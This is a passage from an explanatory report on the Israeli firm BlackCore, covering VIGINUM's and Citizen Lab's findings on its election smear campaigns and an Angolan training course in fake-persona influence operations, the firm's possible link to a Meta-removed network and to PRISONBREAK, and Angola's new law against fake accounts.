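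VIGINUM found Hebrew characters in the metadata of one site and a TikTok account located in Israel. The campaign also shared hashtags and posts associated with ELNET, a pro-Israel organisation. The agency inferred from this that a foreign actor was at least indirectly involved. A French supporter of Israel could have shared ELNET's posts, so the location and the metadata are better evidence of foreign involvement. Other technical clues led the investigators to BlackCore, whose methods resembled the campaign's. The campaign attracted little attention online before the vote.

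VIGINUM also suspected the company of meddling in elections in New York City and Scotland and of operating in Angola and Togo, according to Reuters' *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes* (2026). VIGINUM could not confirm that the French campaign had a client. France asked Israel to explain the company's actions and to help find out who was behind the smears, TRT World reported, but no Israeli answer is known.

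BlackCore had described itself as an "elite influence, cyber, and technology company" that served governments and political campaigns. It erased its online presence after Reuters made enquiries and did not respond to repeated requests for comment, according to L'Orient Today's *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes*.

### A training course in Angola

Citizen Lab published *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* on 17 September 2026. Two of its three authors, Alberto Fittarelli and Maia Scott, had also worked on the PRISONBREAK report. This time they had a record of BlackCore's own work, which described a training programme for government employees in Angola.

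The course began on 19 January 2026 and lasted more than 14 weeks, according to *Фейки, боты и «правильные» комментарии. BlackCore превратила информационные операции в B2B-сервис* ("Fakes, bots and 'correct' comments. BlackCore turned information operations into a B2B service"), Antipov's (2026) summary of the findings for a Russian security site. The trainees studied storytelling, copywriting and social media, then launched real campaigns and reviewed the results. They used Facebook groups and fake personas to spread posts from an invented news page, Agita News.

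A spreadsheet called "FB Activity" listed each post's date, link and assigned persona, and the groups that were to receive it. It named five personas, and the researchers confirmed with high confidence that two were fake. One Agita News post had nearly 200,000 views, more than three times as many as PRISONBREAK's most popular videos. Some deceptive posts drew about 20,000 reactions, and a few later approached 50,000. These figures may overstate real engagement, because a company that sells artificial engagement can also apply it to the posts it shows its customers.

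The researchers could not identify BlackCore's employees or the trainees, or confirm directly that the course had taken place. They judged it highly likely that it had, because the internal record matched accounts and pages that had existed. They tried to reach the company before publication but failed, and its websites were already offline.

A document of this kind, such as a contractor's progress report, could show things that X's data might not, including who ordered PRISONBREAK, what they wanted from it and whether anyone had told the operators about the strike on Evin Prison.

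The case for linking BlackCore to the network that Meta removed is fairly good. VIGINUM's list of places included France, New York, Scotland, Angola and Togo. Meta's network targeted France, the United Kingdom, Angola and Togo, and aimed a small group of automated accounts at the New York mayoral campaign. Two unrelated Israeli companies would be unlikely to choose so many of the same places in the same period.

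The evidence from Angola is less consistent. Meta described the network's messages there as anti-government, but according to Maka Angola's *Uíge* (2026), VIGINUM found 48 suspicious Facebook accounts that promoted the Angolan government and the ruling party, the MPLA. The trainees Citizen Lab described also worked for the state. BlackCore may have served opposing clients, or Meta may have been describing different accounts. This disagreement is a reason to keep Citizen Lab's qualifier, "probably".

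VIGINUM did not name Iran in its June announcement, so the evidence that this network targeted Iranians comes from Meta. If Citizen Lab is right about BlackCore, the company sold an unidentified client anti-government messages aimed at Iran. This makes it more plausible that a private company ran PRISONBREAK, but BlackCore is not known to have been involved.

### A law against fake accounts

Angola's Law No. 6/26, which targets fake accounts, bots, deepfakes and coordinated campaigns, took effect on 4 August 2026. If Citizen Lab's account of the course is correct, Angolan state employees were practising with fake accounts until at least late April, just over three months earlier.

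Maka Angola considered parts of the law useful but warned that it gave the government the power to decide what is true, which the authorities could use against critics while their own fake accounts kept posting. The law has no known connection to PRISONBREAK. Its most relevant provision requires platforms to report what they remove. X's policies already forbade much of what PRISONBREAK did, but X is not known to have reported whether it enforced them. A similar requirement covering the 53 accounts would at least have revealed whether X removed them.
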